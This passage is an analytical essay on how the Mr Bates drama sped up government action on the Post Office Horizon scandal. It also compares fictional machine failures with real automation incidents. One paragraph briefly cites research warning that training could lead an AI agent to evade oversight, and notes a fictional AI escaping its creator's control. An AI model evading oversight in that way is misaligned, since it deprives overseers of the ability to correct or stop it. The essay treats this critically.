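The best evidence that a story can affect policy is *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part ITV drama that aired at the start of January 2024 and told the true story of the subpostmasters' campaign. ITV said 9.2 million people had watched it, according to The Conversation's *Mr Bates vs The Post Office is perfect social realism*. Euronews (2024) put the average at 9.8 million per episode. More than a million people signed a petition to strip Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, of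 an official honour, and she said she would give it up.

The two main proposals for helping the subpostmasters predated the drama. Kemi Badenoch, business secretary at the time, describes one in her *Second Witness Statement* (2024) to the public inquiry. The other appears in the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board's *Post Office Convictions* (2023), a letter from the experts and politicians who advised the government.

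| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Badenoch asks the chancellor to support offers of £100,000 each to people in the compensation scheme for those who sued the Post Office |
| 14 December 2023 | The advisory board asks the government to overturn all of the more than 900 convictions, since the courts have overturned only 93 |
| Early January 2024 | ITV shows the drama |
| 8 January | The Post Office minister, Kevin Hollinrake, discusses the scandal in Parliament |
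| 10 January | The government announces a law to overturn the convictions, and upfront offers of £75,000 |

Hollinrake told Parliament that the programme had "only reinforced our zeal", according to Hansard's *Horizon* (2024). He said 64% of those affected had already received full and final compensation, and cited the board's letter. The government's letter to MPs, *Addressing the Post Office Horizon Scandal* (2024), also referred to the board's recommendation.

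Other people involved gave the drama more credit. Badenoch told the inquiry in November 2024 that it "brought the urgency and raised the prioritisation" of payments, and that she found this extremely disappointing (ITV News, *Badenoch*, 2024). ITV has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but *TV drama changed attitude to Post Office payouts* (Sweney, 2024) reported the same evidence in the *Guardian*. Badenoch's written statement, dated a month earlier, did not mention the drama. It described her own efforts to speed up payments and some initial resistance from the Treasury. The two accounts are compatible, though a former minister has some reason to blame officials for a delay.

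Supporters and opponents of the new law agreed that the drama had hurried it along. Richard Moorhead, a law professor on the advisory board, had backed the December letter and knew how the government had been treating the issue. He had expected the drama to have an impact but "never imagined" the "tidal wave of public and political response", according to Exeter Law School's *Professor Richard Moorhead reflects on the impact of Mr Bates* (2024). In *Post Office Convictions & Compensation* (Read, 2024), Nick Read, then the Post Office's chief executive, welcomed the "spur" the drama had given to efforts to speed things up. A critic in New Law Journal thought the blanket quashing of convictions misguided and blamed the drama for provoking the government into "frenetic hyperactivity".

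The drama almost certainly brought the decision forward, but nobody can say by how much. It had advantages that a story about an imagined failure usually lacks. A judge had already ruled that Horizon's errors were real, a public inquiry was under way, and ministers had a specific proposal from their own advisers. Without that proposal, the government might have taken much longer to turn public anger into a law.

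Journalists had covered the scandal for years without provoking a response on this scale. Martin, O'Mahony and Scott Bray, in *Mr Bates vs the Post Office*, attribute the difference partly to the drama's structure and scheduling, and partly to how it depicted psychological violence against individual subpostmasters, including gaslighting (making people doubt their own memory or judgement). This explanation fits the case, because the Post Office had told people who were right about their accounts that they must be wrong. But it would be hard to separate the effect of those scenes from that of the large audience.

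### A will and a master switch

Fiction often gives the machine a purpose of its own, which provides the hero with an opponent. Calvin thinks the Machines are carrying out a plan, VIXAL-4 has escaped its creator's control, and Kuno complains that Forster's Machine "proceeds — but not to our goal". The systems in the best-documented real failures had no purpose of their own. Knight Capital's router kept buying and selling because a programmer had moved a counter years earlier, and the relays that disconnected Spain's solar plants were following fixed settings.

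Those cases mostly involved conventional software, so they are weak evidence about what an AI agent might do. Nannini and colleagues warn that training could lead an agent to evade oversight, which is closer to Asimov's story than to what happened at Knight. But an overseer who watches only for malicious machines will miss ordinary software failures, such as a stalled alarm program.

Fiction also tends to centralise its systems. Forster's whole civilisation depends on a power station in France. In practice, a system may have no single point at which someone can stop it. When Waymo suspended its service in San Francisco, this stopped new rides but did not clear its cars from the junctions. The generators that disconnected in Spain belonged to many companies. *Brazil* is more realistic, since no single office could have prevented Buttle's death just by switching off a machine.

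Recovery is also harder in the stories than in most of the real cases. The people who lose control never regain it in any of the four works, but Spain's transmission grid and Britain's flight-planning system were both working again within a day. The exception is Horizon, even though it was only an accounting program. Twenty years passed between its introduction and the ruling that its bugs had caused false shortfalls. The delay came largely from an institution that would not admit the fault, which resembles Gilliam's ministry much more than a machine that prevents people from switching it off.

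Fiction rarely gives a fair account of what automation does well. Asimov is unusual in starting from a world where machines have ended famine. During the San Francisco blackout, many of Waymo's cars successfully crossed junctions where the traffic lights were out, but routine successes offer little drama for a film.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports concentrate on causes and repairs, so they often include little about the people affected. San Francisco's filing on the blackout records how long an ambulance was delayed but not what happened to the patient. In *Brazil*, by contrast, the camera stays on the widow's face while Sam tries to explain the error that killed her husband. The ministry's only response to her loss is a refund cheque, and her face shows how inadequate it is. A critic in The Dissolve's *Brazil* forum called the shot the film's most poignant long take.

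A drama can also show why someone gives in to a system she believes is wrong. An official record may list a guilty plea or a repaid shortfall as a single event. A drama can take several scenes to show the kind of pressure that led Jo Hamilton to plead guilty, which makes that pressure much easier to understand.

Incident reports usually concentrate on the hours around a failure, but Forster's "The Machine Stops" shows people learning to put up with one over years. Vashti complains about the sighs in her music at first, then stops noticing them and comes to hear them as part of the melody. A committee that judged the Machine by the number of complaints would have seen fewer of them and wrongly concluded that the music was improving.
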